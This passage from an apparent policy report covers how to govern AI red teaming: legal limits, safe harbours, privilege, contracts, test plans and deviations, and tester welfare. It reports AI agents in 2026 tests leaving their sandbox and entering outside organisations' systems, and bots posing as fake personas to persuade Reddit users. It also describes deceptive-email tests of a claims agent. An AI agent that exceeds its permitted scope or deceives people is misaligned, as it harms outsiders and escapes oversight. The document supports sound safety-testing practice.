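In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Act lists academic research and journalism as examples of reasonable excuses. It does not mention company red teaming, which might also qualify. Counsel can reduce this risk by requiring testers to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous topics and to end an attempt once the model starts to comply.

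### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

The strictest limits apply to child sexual abuse imagery. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the law in the United States, where intentionally generating such images is illegal even for a test. Developers generally may not hold the images or train on them, though they can use digital fingerprints to recognise known ones. Reporting hotlines may hold the images but not generate them. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to do both, but may lack the money or expertise to test AI models.

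Developers therefore test with lawful substitutes or avoid the subject. Kale and colleagues, for example, used a substitute when they trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses, although no training picture had shown the combination. This suggests that a developer can't rule out abuse imagery just because the training data contained none. The experiment doesn't show whether a product's safeguards would block a real request. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) offers another partial solution, a way to assess, without producing any images, whether someone has adapted an image model for abuse.

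*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that US federal law offers testers no protection. Congress does not appear to have changed this since. A Senate bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* would protect companies that screen their training data in good faith, but not those that test finished models.

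An Arkansas law signed in April 2025 exempts AI safety evaluations conducted in good faith, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse*. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as work done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer, which seems to leave out researchers who work alone. Mithani points out that such state exemptions do not protect anyone from stricter federal laws. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks more states to create a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who act in good faith within set limits.

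Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow federal safe harbour. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter protecting testers, but a later administration could withdraw it. Opponents fear that offenders would pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors, which would cover a company red team but not independent academics.

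The UK has chosen to have the government authorise testers. In the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing for child sexual abuse material or exposed them to significant legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers, which can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to test. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

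This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them, which apparently had not happened by early December 2026. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a tool adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, though the offence is apparently not yet in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and that the testing defence could let relevant organisations possess such tools.

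A red-team policy should therefore forbid any deliberate attempt to generate abuse imagery unless counsel holds specific legal authority for it. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that lawful tests can unexpectedly produce illegal content, so the policy also needs a procedure for accidents. The coalition, an industry group, has written a standard template for reporting such content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house. The template states that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. A tester who sees such an image should stop, make no copies, and call a person named in the plan. Even forwarding the image to a colleague for a second opinion could be an offence.

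### Protection for good-faith testers

A company may sue outside researchers who test its AI system without an invitation, or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the paper, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reports that none of the seven leading developers studied offered comprehensive protection.

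Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne already had a safe harbour for security research, but harmful or biased output is not always a security flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid outsiders to look for ways around particular safeguards. These paid programmes authorise only the people, models and methods in their terms, so they are much narrower than what Longpre and co-authors proposed.

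Governments have done less to protect researchers. Mithani notes that a 2022 Justice Department policy excludes good-faith security research from charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills.

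A company's own safe harbour is limited too, because it can waive only its own rights. The insurer can promise not to sue someone who finds a flaw in its claims agent, but it can't make that promise for its mail host. Publishing a safe harbour is still worthwhile, since a researcher who fears a lawsuit may tell nobody about the flaw. The policy should also promise the insurer's own testers legal support for anything they do within the approved plan.

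### Whether to put the results under legal privilege

Legal privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court proceedings. A company's opponents in a lawsuit would want its red-team reports, which can prove that it knew about a flaw. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke think US courts would probably protect a report if lawyers directed the testing to advise on legal compliance and the company handled the results properly. They found no ruling directly on this question, and no court seems to have settled it since. The closest decision may be *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge protected prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. Those lawyers were preparing to sue, so the decision offers little guidance for a company that tests its own product.

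To decide whether attorney-client privilege protects a communication, most courts would ask whether its main purpose was legal advice or business. Testing a hiring tool for illegal discrimination has a clear legal purpose, but a general check of a chatbot's performance does not, even if a lawyer is copied on every email. If an outside firm does the testing, Eichen and colleagues advise having outside counsel hire and direct it, stating the legal purpose in the contract, and using a different firm for the company's ordinary tests.

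A company can also lose privilege by sharing the report. Showing it to a regulator may waive privilege over related documents too, and sharing even a summary can put privilege over the full report at risk. Inside the company, only employees who need the report for their work may see it.

Eichen and colleagues recommend separate legal and business tests, following the example of Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and kept the lawyers' investigation privileged. Later companies had less success with similar claims of privilege. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach. The bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit, and had shared this one with about 50 employees and several regulators. In 2021 another court rejected the law firm Clark Hill's claim that it had run two separate investigations, because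 the supposed business investigation had produced no comparable findings. A company that wants this protection must therefore pay for two real tests.

The best argument for routing tests through counsel is that it encourages candour, because people write less down if they expect an opponent to read it. DLA Piper, a law firm that sells such testing, argues in *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) that technical teams often can't foresee legal problems, and that companies face delays and costly repairs if they call in lawyers just before launch. This supports involving lawyers early, but it doesn't justify keeping the results secret.

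Secrecy makes flaws harder to fix. The engineers who could repair a flaw may not be allowed to read about it, and another team with the same flaw may never hear of it. Outside evaluators can't check a report that the company is afraid to show them. Secrecy may also protect the company less than it expects, since privilege covers the report but not the facts in it. Opposing lawyers can question employees about a flaw even if they know about it only from the privileged report.

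Privilege also conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' advice to document risk decisions as a defence. To use that record in court, the company must reveal it, and courts do not let a company disclose the helpful parts and withhold the rest.

For most exercises, these drawbacks outweigh an uncertain benefit. The insurer should treat its test of deceptive emails as ordinary business and circulate the findings to everyone who can act on them. If it suspects that the agent underpays customers of a particular ethnic group, counsel could direct a separate privileged test for that. In either case, lawyers can put legal analysis in a separate memo so that engineers can share the factual report freely.

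### The contract with an outside evaluator

Besides the terms on redaction and publication, the contract should settle the following points.

| Clause | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Permission | Systems, accounts, testers, dates and methods; written consents from third parties |
| Isolation | Who checks that the test environment can't reach outside systems, how, and how often |
| Halting | Who on each side can stop the test, and how to reach them at any hour |
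| Notification | Who tells whom about an incident, and by what deadline |
| Unlawful material | What testers must not try to produce, and who takes over if it appears |
| Personal data | What the evaluator may see, where it may store it, and its duties under data protection law |
| Subcontractors and AI tools | Whether the evaluator may pass on work or enter results into another company's model |
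| Status of the report | Whether counsel directs the work, and who may read the results |
| Records | What each side keeps, and when it deletes the rest |
| Staff concerns | A statement that confidentiality terms do not stop anyone from reporting a danger to the authorities |
| Liability | Who pays for harm to third parties, what insurance each side holds, and who defends individual testers |

When two organisations share a test environment, each can easily assume that the other has checked that it is isolated. The contract's isolation clause should therefore name one side to perform the check and the other to confirm it, with dated evidence before the test starts and after every change to the set-up. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed its incidents on a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had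 no access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, contributed.

The notification clause can't rely on the affected organisation to report an intrusion, because two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed it. Whoever sees the first sign of an intrusion should call the control team at once, and the company that ordered the test should inform the affected organisation. If the company misses the agreed deadline, the evaluator should be free to warn the organisation directly, which a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent.

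A cap on liability binds only the two parties that sign the contract. An organisation harmed by the test can still sue either of them for the full loss, so both should check that their insurance covers damage caused by an AI agent.

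## Test plans and the approval of deviations

Within the limits set by permissions and contracts, the test plan specifies what one team will do in one exercise, and therefore what counts as a deviation. If the plan is too vague, no tester can breach it, and the control team has no agreed grounds for halting any testing.

### What a test plan must fix

The plan should begin with the decision that the results will inform. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, recommends naming the person who will make that decision, because otherwise the team may write a compelling report that nobody has to act on. Whether red teaming is the right method also depends on the decision. The essay describes a NIST pilot in which 51 red teamers tried to make AI applications break their own rules. NIST designed the exercise to test whether the applications would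 protect certain information under attack, not to resemble ordinary use. An insurer that wants to know how often its agent underpays honest customers needs a different kind of test.

The insurer's plan might contain these entries:

| What the plan fixes | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to raise the agent's payment limit to €5,000; the sponsor decides |
| System version | Model version, instructions, connected tools and settings on the first day |
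| Safeguards | Fraud filter on; payment limit set to €5,000 |
| Scope | A copy of the agent, 200 made-up customers and a dummy bank account |
| Exclusions | The live agent, the live mailbox and the mail host's servers |
| Permitted methods | Deceptive emails, with attachments of the listed types |
| Forbidden methods | Contacting staff or customers; attacking the mail software |
| People | Three named testers; the control team lead and a deputy, with phone numbers |
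| Dates | Ten working days, 9:00 to 18:00 |
| Attempts and scoring | 50 attempts per type of email; the agent fails if it orders a payment that the insurer does not owe or reveals another customer's data |
| Evidence | Every email, reply and action by the agent, including failed attacks |
| Stop conditions | Any real customer's data, any real bank account, any contact with an outside system |

"The claims agent" is too vague a description of the system. Its behaviour depends on the model version, instructions, filters, memory, tools and sampling settings (which control how much its answers vary). If a supplier won't disclose one of these, the essay advises recording the gap as a limitation of the test.

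The insurer can test with the safeguards on to learn what a fraudster would face today, or with them off to learn what the model would do for someone who had already got past them. The choice depends on the decision the test is meant to inform, because the insurer cannot use results from one set-up to answer the other question. A test without safeguards also needs stricter isolation.

Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to list the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that is too important for a particular kind of test. Testers will still find systems that the planners forgot, so any system on neither list should count as out of scope.

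A stop condition should be something a tester can observe, such as "stop if a real customer's name appears". A condition like "stop if the test becomes dangerous" leaves the tester with a difficult judgement. The template by Scarfone and colleagues also calls for a contact list that testers can read at a glance and a process for resuming the test. The plan should specify whether testers may keep exploring a severe finding after confirming it or must save the evidence and wait.

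### Rules from older testing fields

Laboratories that test chemicals, pesticides and medicines have long had separate rules for intended and unintended departures from a study plan. The OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998) contains the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which apply to safety studies that companies submit to regulators. The Principles define an amendment as "an intended change to the study plan" and a deviation as "an unintended departure from the study plan". Both terms apply only after the study director has signed the plan. They correspond respectively to planned and unplanned deviations in a red-team policy.

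The study director, who is responsible for the whole study, must justify each amendment, approve it with a dated signature and keep it with the plan. Staff must report deviations directly to the director. Each deviation needs a dated description and explanation, which the director keeps with the raw data so that anyone who reanalyses the data will find it. The director also documents how the deviation affected the quality of the study. Quality-assurance staff who take no part in the study carry out inspections to check whether people are following the plan.

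The OECD allows a general plan for short, routine studies, with a supplement for each study. A company that repeats the same red-team test every month could do the same, as long as each supplement records the current version of the system and has its own approval.

The EU's rules for red-team attacks on financial firms' live systems divide authority more strictly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires both the firm's control team lead and the supervising authority's test managers to approve any change to the red team's plan, including its timeline, scope and targets. Testers need authorisation to include out-of-scope systems. The control team reviews the possible effects on the financial sector throughout the test, and its lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical services at risk. An AI red-team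 policy can likewise let one person stop a test while requiring more than one person's approval to widen it.

These fields also make deviations visible to people who read only the final report. The EU rules require the testers' report and the later summary for the authority to list any deviations from the plan. The software-testing standard 29119-3 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) includes a heading for "deviations from planned testing" in the test completion report. The draft of that standard, *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2020), also requires test documents to log all changes and identify the people who sign them off.

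### What does not carry over to AI systems

The OECD lets study directors approve changes to the studies they run, but a red-team lead should not have that power. The OECD's assessment of deviations also focuses on data quality. A red-team deviation can harm people who are not involved in the test, so the control team has to check for harm before it considers the data.

AI systems add a further difficulty because their outputs vary between runs. The insurer's agent may refuse the instructions in a deceptive email on one run and follow them on the next. The plan can fix what the testers do and how they set up the system but not what the model answers, so a surprising answer is a test result rather than a deviation.

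However, an agent can leave the scope without any tester intending it, as happened in the summer of 2026 in the tests that reached other organisations' systems. The policy should count this as an unplanned deviation even if every tester followed the plan.

Variation also makes the number of attempts part of the test. Suppose a certain email fools the agent 2% of the time. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. A tester who adds 49 attempts after the first one fails has changed the test, even though the email is the same. If the report mentions only the success, the sponsor can't tell whether the email fools the agent rarely or often.

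Finally, a supplier may update an AI model overnight during the test and withdraw the old version, whereas a laboratory can keep a sample of the chemical it tested. The control team should check the version every day. If it has changed, the team should report the results from before and after the change as two separate tests.

### How to approve a planned deviation

A planned deviation needs approval before anyone acts on it.

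1. The tester describes the change in writing and explains what the team can't learn without it.
2. The red-team lead assesses the risk again for the whole test, because the original assessment assumed the original conditions.
3. Counsel, the ethics adviser and the privacy officer review the request if it affects advice they gave on the plan.
4. A named approver accepts, narrows or refuses it. The control team lead can approve small changes within the scope, such as a new type of attachment. Whoever signed the plan decides on any change that adds a system, involves real people or their data, or switches off a safeguard.
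5. The approver sets an expiry date, after which the original plan applies again.
6. The red-team lead issues a new version of the plan, and the control team checks any new precautions before testing resumes.

On the fourth day of the insurer's test, the testers realise that the copy of the agent lacks the spam filter that protects the live mailbox. Their emails reach the copy every time, but the filter might block them in practice. They ask to send the emails to the live agent instead.

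The reason is good, since the sponsor needs to know whether a real fraudster would succeed, but the risk assessment looks very different. The live agent can pay out real money, the test could disrupt the agent and delay real claims, and the mail host has not agreed to a test. The sponsor, who signed the plan, should first ask whether the security officer could put the same filter in front of the copy. Testing the copy with the filter would answer most of the question at little risk.

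If the filter works only on the host's own servers, the sponsor might approve a narrower request. Once the host has consented in writing, the testers may send 20 emails over two evenings. All the emails concern made-up policies for which the bank blocks payments, and a claims manager who can disconnect the agent watches the test. The approval expires at 22:00 on the second evening, even if the testers have sent only 12 emails, because testing on the live agent could otherwise become routine.

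Testers can do less than the plan allows without approval, but they need approval to do more, even in urgent cases. If they can't reach the approver or a deputy, the original plan still applies.

### How to handle an unplanned deviation

The team discovers an unplanned deviation only once it has happened, so the procedure starts with limiting the damage.

1. **Stop.** The tester halts the affected work without asking anyone.
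2. **Contain.** The tester and the control team cut off whatever access or connection caused the problem, without deleting evidence.
3. **Record.** The tester writes down what happened and when, and keeps observations separate from guesses.
4. **Assess harm.** The control team finds out whom or what the deviation affected. If the deviation counts as an incident, the policy's rules on incidents apply too.
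5. **Decide which results still count.** The control team lead keeps, qualifies or discards each group of results and gives the reason.
6. **Restart.** Whoever signed the plan approves a restart once the team has dealt with the cause.

If a deviation is found after the test, the team holds back the report until it has finished assessing the deviation. Assessing a trivial slip, such as sending 51 emails instead of 50, might take five minutes and one line in the deviation log.

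Suppose a tester asks the test copy about a made-up customer and receives a real woman's address and diagnosis, because somebody had filled the copy from a backup of the live system. The tester stops and phones the control team, without pasting the reply into a message. The control team lead takes the copy offline and restricts access to the logs. The privacy officer then works out how many real records the copy held, who could read them, and whether the agent had sent any to the company that supplies the model.

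The payments that the agent wrongly ordered probably still count as findings, because the real records did not change its payment rules. The leak is also a finding, and a more serious one than a leak of made-up data. But the team can't rely on the attempts that seemed to reveal nothing, because the testers were looking for made-up names and may have overlooked real ones. Someone with permission to see the data must search the logs, or the team must repeat those attempts on a clean copy.

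If a manager approves a deviation after it has happened, the approval can authorise what happens next. The record should still classify the deviation as unplanned and show the dates of both the deviation and the approval.

### Published departures at Microsoft and Anthropic

Companies rarely publish deviations from individual test plans. The best-known cases concern company-wide rules about testing and release.

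In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using the model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that it had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had reviewed them only after they had run. An approval rule is weak if engineers can start a trial without approval. The insurer could require the person who opens access to a system to see the signed plan first.

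Anthropic disclosed its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings on its page about the policy:

- It completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others, although an ambiguous passage might have required it to update the policy too.
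- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers.
- Evaluations in one field did not aim to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" that the policy mentioned, a safety margin for models' growth between tests.

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work.

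The disclosure is unusually specific, and it shows that Anthropic looked for lapses and assessed the harm. But the company was judging itself, and it doubled an interval it had missed by three days. A planned deviation of one week, with a reason and an expiry date, would have solved the immediate problem without changing the rule. The missing techniques were potentially more serious than the late finish, because a model can look safer than it is if testers don't bring out its full ability. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's ability.

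In a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that under the more flexible rules "practically nothing is predefined". Anthropic made the rules more flexible still in a February 2026 rewrite. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the company's safety roadmaps as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

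Staff learn to ignore rules that their company routinely breaks, but a rule too loose to break produces no deviations to examine. If a red team keeps requesting the same exception, the company should consider changing the rule. It should record that change separately from the lapses that prompted it, and someone who was not responsible for those lapses should approve it.

A red-team policy could borrow two practices from Anthropic. The company published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and keeps a dated list of them, so an outsider can check which rules applied on a given day. It also revised its procedure for reporting non-compliance in February 2026. The procedure, which covers protection from retaliation, now gives staff more ways to report and lets them ask informally about a possible violation. A tester who is unsure whether an attack fits the plan needs a similar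 way to ask without accusing anyone.

### Whether strict plans stifle exploration

Testers may object that detailed plans make them predictable, while real attackers can change their approach without approval. A promising idea can also lose its value while testers wait for a decision. Anthropic's late evaluations give this objection some support, since the company believes the three extra days improved them.

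*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* acknowledges that a plan can do this if it dictates every prompt. It proposes fixing the target, the testers' authority, the safety limits and the standard of evidence, and letting testers improvise within those constraints. The EU's rules for financial firms are similar. They give testers at least 12 weeks for active attacks, and the plan lists in advance some of the help, or "leg-ups", that the control team may offer if testers get stuck, so a foreseeable change of course doesn't require a new plan.

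The insurer could reserve three of its ten days for exploration. On those days, testers may attack the copy with any method the plan does not forbid, including attachments of unlisted types. They log everything and stop at a fixed hour.

Scope limits exploration only if something enforces it, so the control team must check the test environment's isolation before the exploratory days begin.

Exploratory results also need a second test. A tester who tries 300 variations and finds one that works has shown that the agent can fail, but not how often it does. The team should run that variation a preset number of times before anyone quotes a failure rate.

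No published experiment seems to compare how many flaws red teams find under tight and loose plans. A company can still use its own records to check how many deviations testers request and how long they wait for an answer. If they wait two days for permission to use a new type of attachment, the plan is too narrow or the approver is too busy.

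## Ethics review and the welfare of testers

The ethics reviewer advises on whether a test that counsel considers lawful should go ahead, and on what terms. Suppose the insurer's testers plan to write 50 emails from made-up parents whose child has just died, to find out whether a sad story makes the claims agent careless. No law forbids this, and real fraudsters may well try it, but writing the emails could distress a tester who has lost a child. The reviewer could recommend that volunteers write five emails and send each one ten times, which keeps the number of attempts but gives less variety.

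### Why university rules rarely apply

University review boards make similar judgements about research on people. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as, roughly, a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or using their identifiable private information. Most red teaming meets neither definition, because the testers study a model and the company wants to fix its own product. The rules also apply mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts.

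Companies can experiment on people without an ethics board's approval. In 2014, according to Swissinfo, Facebook drew criticism for secretly changing thousands of users' news feeds to see how friends' posts affected their mood. Cornell University, whose researchers had worked on the study, said its board had not needed to review it because Facebook had collected the data.

Testers can also lack protection. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of low-status South Korean universities to make chatbots produce insults about people like themselves. The testers were the research subjects, and a university board reviewed the study. If a company ran the same session only to find faults in its chatbot, US rules probably wouldn't require a review, even though the insults would hurt the testers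 just as much.

### The four Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security published, is a better model for red teaming because it covers computer research that affects people indirectly. It adapts three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to biomedical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth. The insurer could apply them like this:

- **Respect for persons.** People should decide for themselves whether to take part. The insurer tells testers about the bereavement emails before they accept the work.
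- **Beneficence.** Researchers should reduce likely harms and weigh the rest against the benefits. The insurer has testers write five emails if five are enough.
- **Justice.** No group should carry an unfair share of the burden. The insurer doesn't leave the most upsetting work to contractors without sick pay.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results. The insurer records who approved the test and tells anyone it harms.

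The privacy group EPIC (2012) objected that principles of this kind are non-binding, can't be enforced and give individuals few rights. A company can partly answer this objection by writing the principles into its red-team policy, which binds its staff. Outsiders would still have no rights under the policy.

Principles also leave room for dispute about what counts as harm. *Beyond IRBs* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2021) describes one camp that reduces privacy to money and another that sees any collection of personal data as an affront to dignity. Red-team leads may not be well qualified to settle such disputes, since Majumdar and colleagues report that most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in ethics and law. The policy should therefore base the decision to hold a full review on facts that a lead can easily check.

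| Who could be hurt | What triggers a full review |
|---|---|
| Testers | Material about abuse, violence, suicide or a child's death; playing an abuser or extremist; testers chosen because they belong to a group the model may insult |
| People outside the test | A live system; real people's data; deceiving anyone; an agent that can contact outsiders |
| The public | Instructions for weapons or cyberattacks; a capable model without its safeguards; an attack that may work on other companies' products |

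### What the evidence shows about harm to testers

Red teamers help to create disturbing material, whereas content moderators look at material that other people have made. A tester might write as a white supremacist, get the model to reply in kind, document the reply and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks. They cite studies in which US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. They also cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real.

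These parallels make harm plausible, but killing someone is very different from prompting a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data on red teamers, and they acknowledge that the testers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and there is still not much.

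Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people working in content moderation, data labelling or red teaming and interviewed 22. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some felt worse about themselves the better they became at making a model misbehave. In the survey, though, average sleep quality was fair to good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, so the study can't show how common these problems are among red teamers.

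Kim and colleagues measured the effects more directly, by questioning 20 testers before and after a 45-minute session. Distress and negative emotions both rose by a large amount. The testers also felt afterwards that society saw their group less favourably, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Even so, 14 said the session was too short. Counselling was available for a week afterwards, but nobody reported lasting distress.

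This study could understate the risk to a company's testers, because the researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible signs of trauma and an unscreened team might react worse. It could also overstate the risk, since most testers don't spend their time provoking insults against themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether provoking the insults did more harm than reading them would have.

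Studies of content moderators are larger, but their headline figures should be read with caution. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators outside the United States. On a questionnaire, 48.5% of them scored above the cut-off for probable depression. The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Five of the 19 scored above the cut-off for PTSD on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one of them with the disorder. The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in none of the comparison group. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been ill.

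These rates don't transfer to red teamers, who may see less material and different kinds of it. The red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40. The findings on working conditions are more likely to transfer. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who rated their workplace culture lower had more symptoms of depression. But depression can make people judge their workplace more harshly, and in the US sample the ratings did not predict symptoms three months later.

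Testers can also suffer from workload and worry, whatever material they see. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, had taken leave for their mental health or received counselling (summarised in Lee Won-ji, 2026, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, "Are we making a monster?"). Four people familiar with the matter linked the strain to intense testing before model releases and to the unexpectedly fast spread and improvement of AI. A less crowded test schedule might help with the first problem, but a limit on disturbing images would not help with either.

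### Which protections are worth having

**The right to refuse** is easy to grant and should apply to every test. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students tested image generators, told participants before recruitment and again at the start that they could drop out without consequences. Repeating the offer makes sense because people can't fully judge the material until they have seen some of it. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and one tester stopped ten minutes before the end. A contractor paid per finding loses income by stopping early, so the insurer should pay for the time booked. It should not ask testers why they refused or mention the refusal in a performance review.

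Each test plan should describe the material testers are likely to see, because a warning at hiring isn't enough. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as routine tasks become automated, human workers increasingly get the complex and sensitive ones.

Evidence for **limits on exposure** is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that people with more weekly exposure or longer unbroken sessions tended to sleep worse. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms, but their moderators typically spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, so the study offers little evidence about an eight-hour day. A limit of 90 minutes per session would be a reasonable starting point. That was the median session for red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, so many teams could adopt it without losing much time. Testers can also blur images, mute sound or use prompts written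 by someone else. One red teamer found it reassuring not to have invented the prompts.

**Rotation** has the weakest evidence. Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea from social work, where a varied caseload is meant to prevent exhaustion, but no one seems to have tested it on red teamers. Replacing the people on a difficult test exposes more people to the material and wastes what the first group learned. The insurer could instead vary each tester's work, for example by scheduling bereavement emails in the morning and payment limit checks in the afternoon.

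Counselling helps only if testers trust it. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only 48 of 67 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues or had access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Some moderators feared that counsellors would report to their employer. The insurer should pay for an outside counsellor who tells it nothing about individual testers, and should give testers paid time to talk to each other after a difficult session.

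Pendse and colleagues also recommend "de-roling", a routine that actors use to separate themselves from a character. A tester could, for example, use one computer profile for attacks and another for everything else. Nobody appears to have measured whether this helps red teamers, but it takes little effort.

### People who never agreed to take part

A test can affect people who don't know it exists, as happened when agents in a UK test contacted strangers. The best-documented recent case of researchers testing AI on people without their consent is a persuasion experiment at the University of Zurich.

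The experiment ran on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI bots wrote 1,783 comments, by The Decoder's count. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. These personalised replies were the most persuasive, succeeding 18% of the time. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended.

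A university ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, the researchers presented it as one of four studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots. The committee advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that this advice was not binding and that the researchers did not follow it. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews.

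The claim that the design changed after the committee's review is less certain. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, states as fact that the committee approved arguments based on values and that the researchers then switched to personalised replies without asking. Notebookcheck attributes the accusation to the forum's moderators, who seem to be its original source. Ho (2025) reports that the university told the Washington Post the committee had reviewed the use of chatbots in online forums, but this doesn't settle whether the committee knew about the personalisation. The accusation is plausible, but the committee does not appear to have published anything that confirms it.

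If the accusation is true, requiring changed plans to go back to the reviewer could have caught the change. If it is false, the committee knew about the personalisation, and its advice still failed to protect the users. Either way, the review had a serious weakness, because nobody had to respond to the committee's advice before the experiment began.

The best argument for the secrecy is that real propagandists don't announce themselves, and users who knew which comments came from a bot would have reacted differently. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate on a forum where some accounts were bots, without telling them which. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, says that study participants are providing a service and must be told about even low risks.

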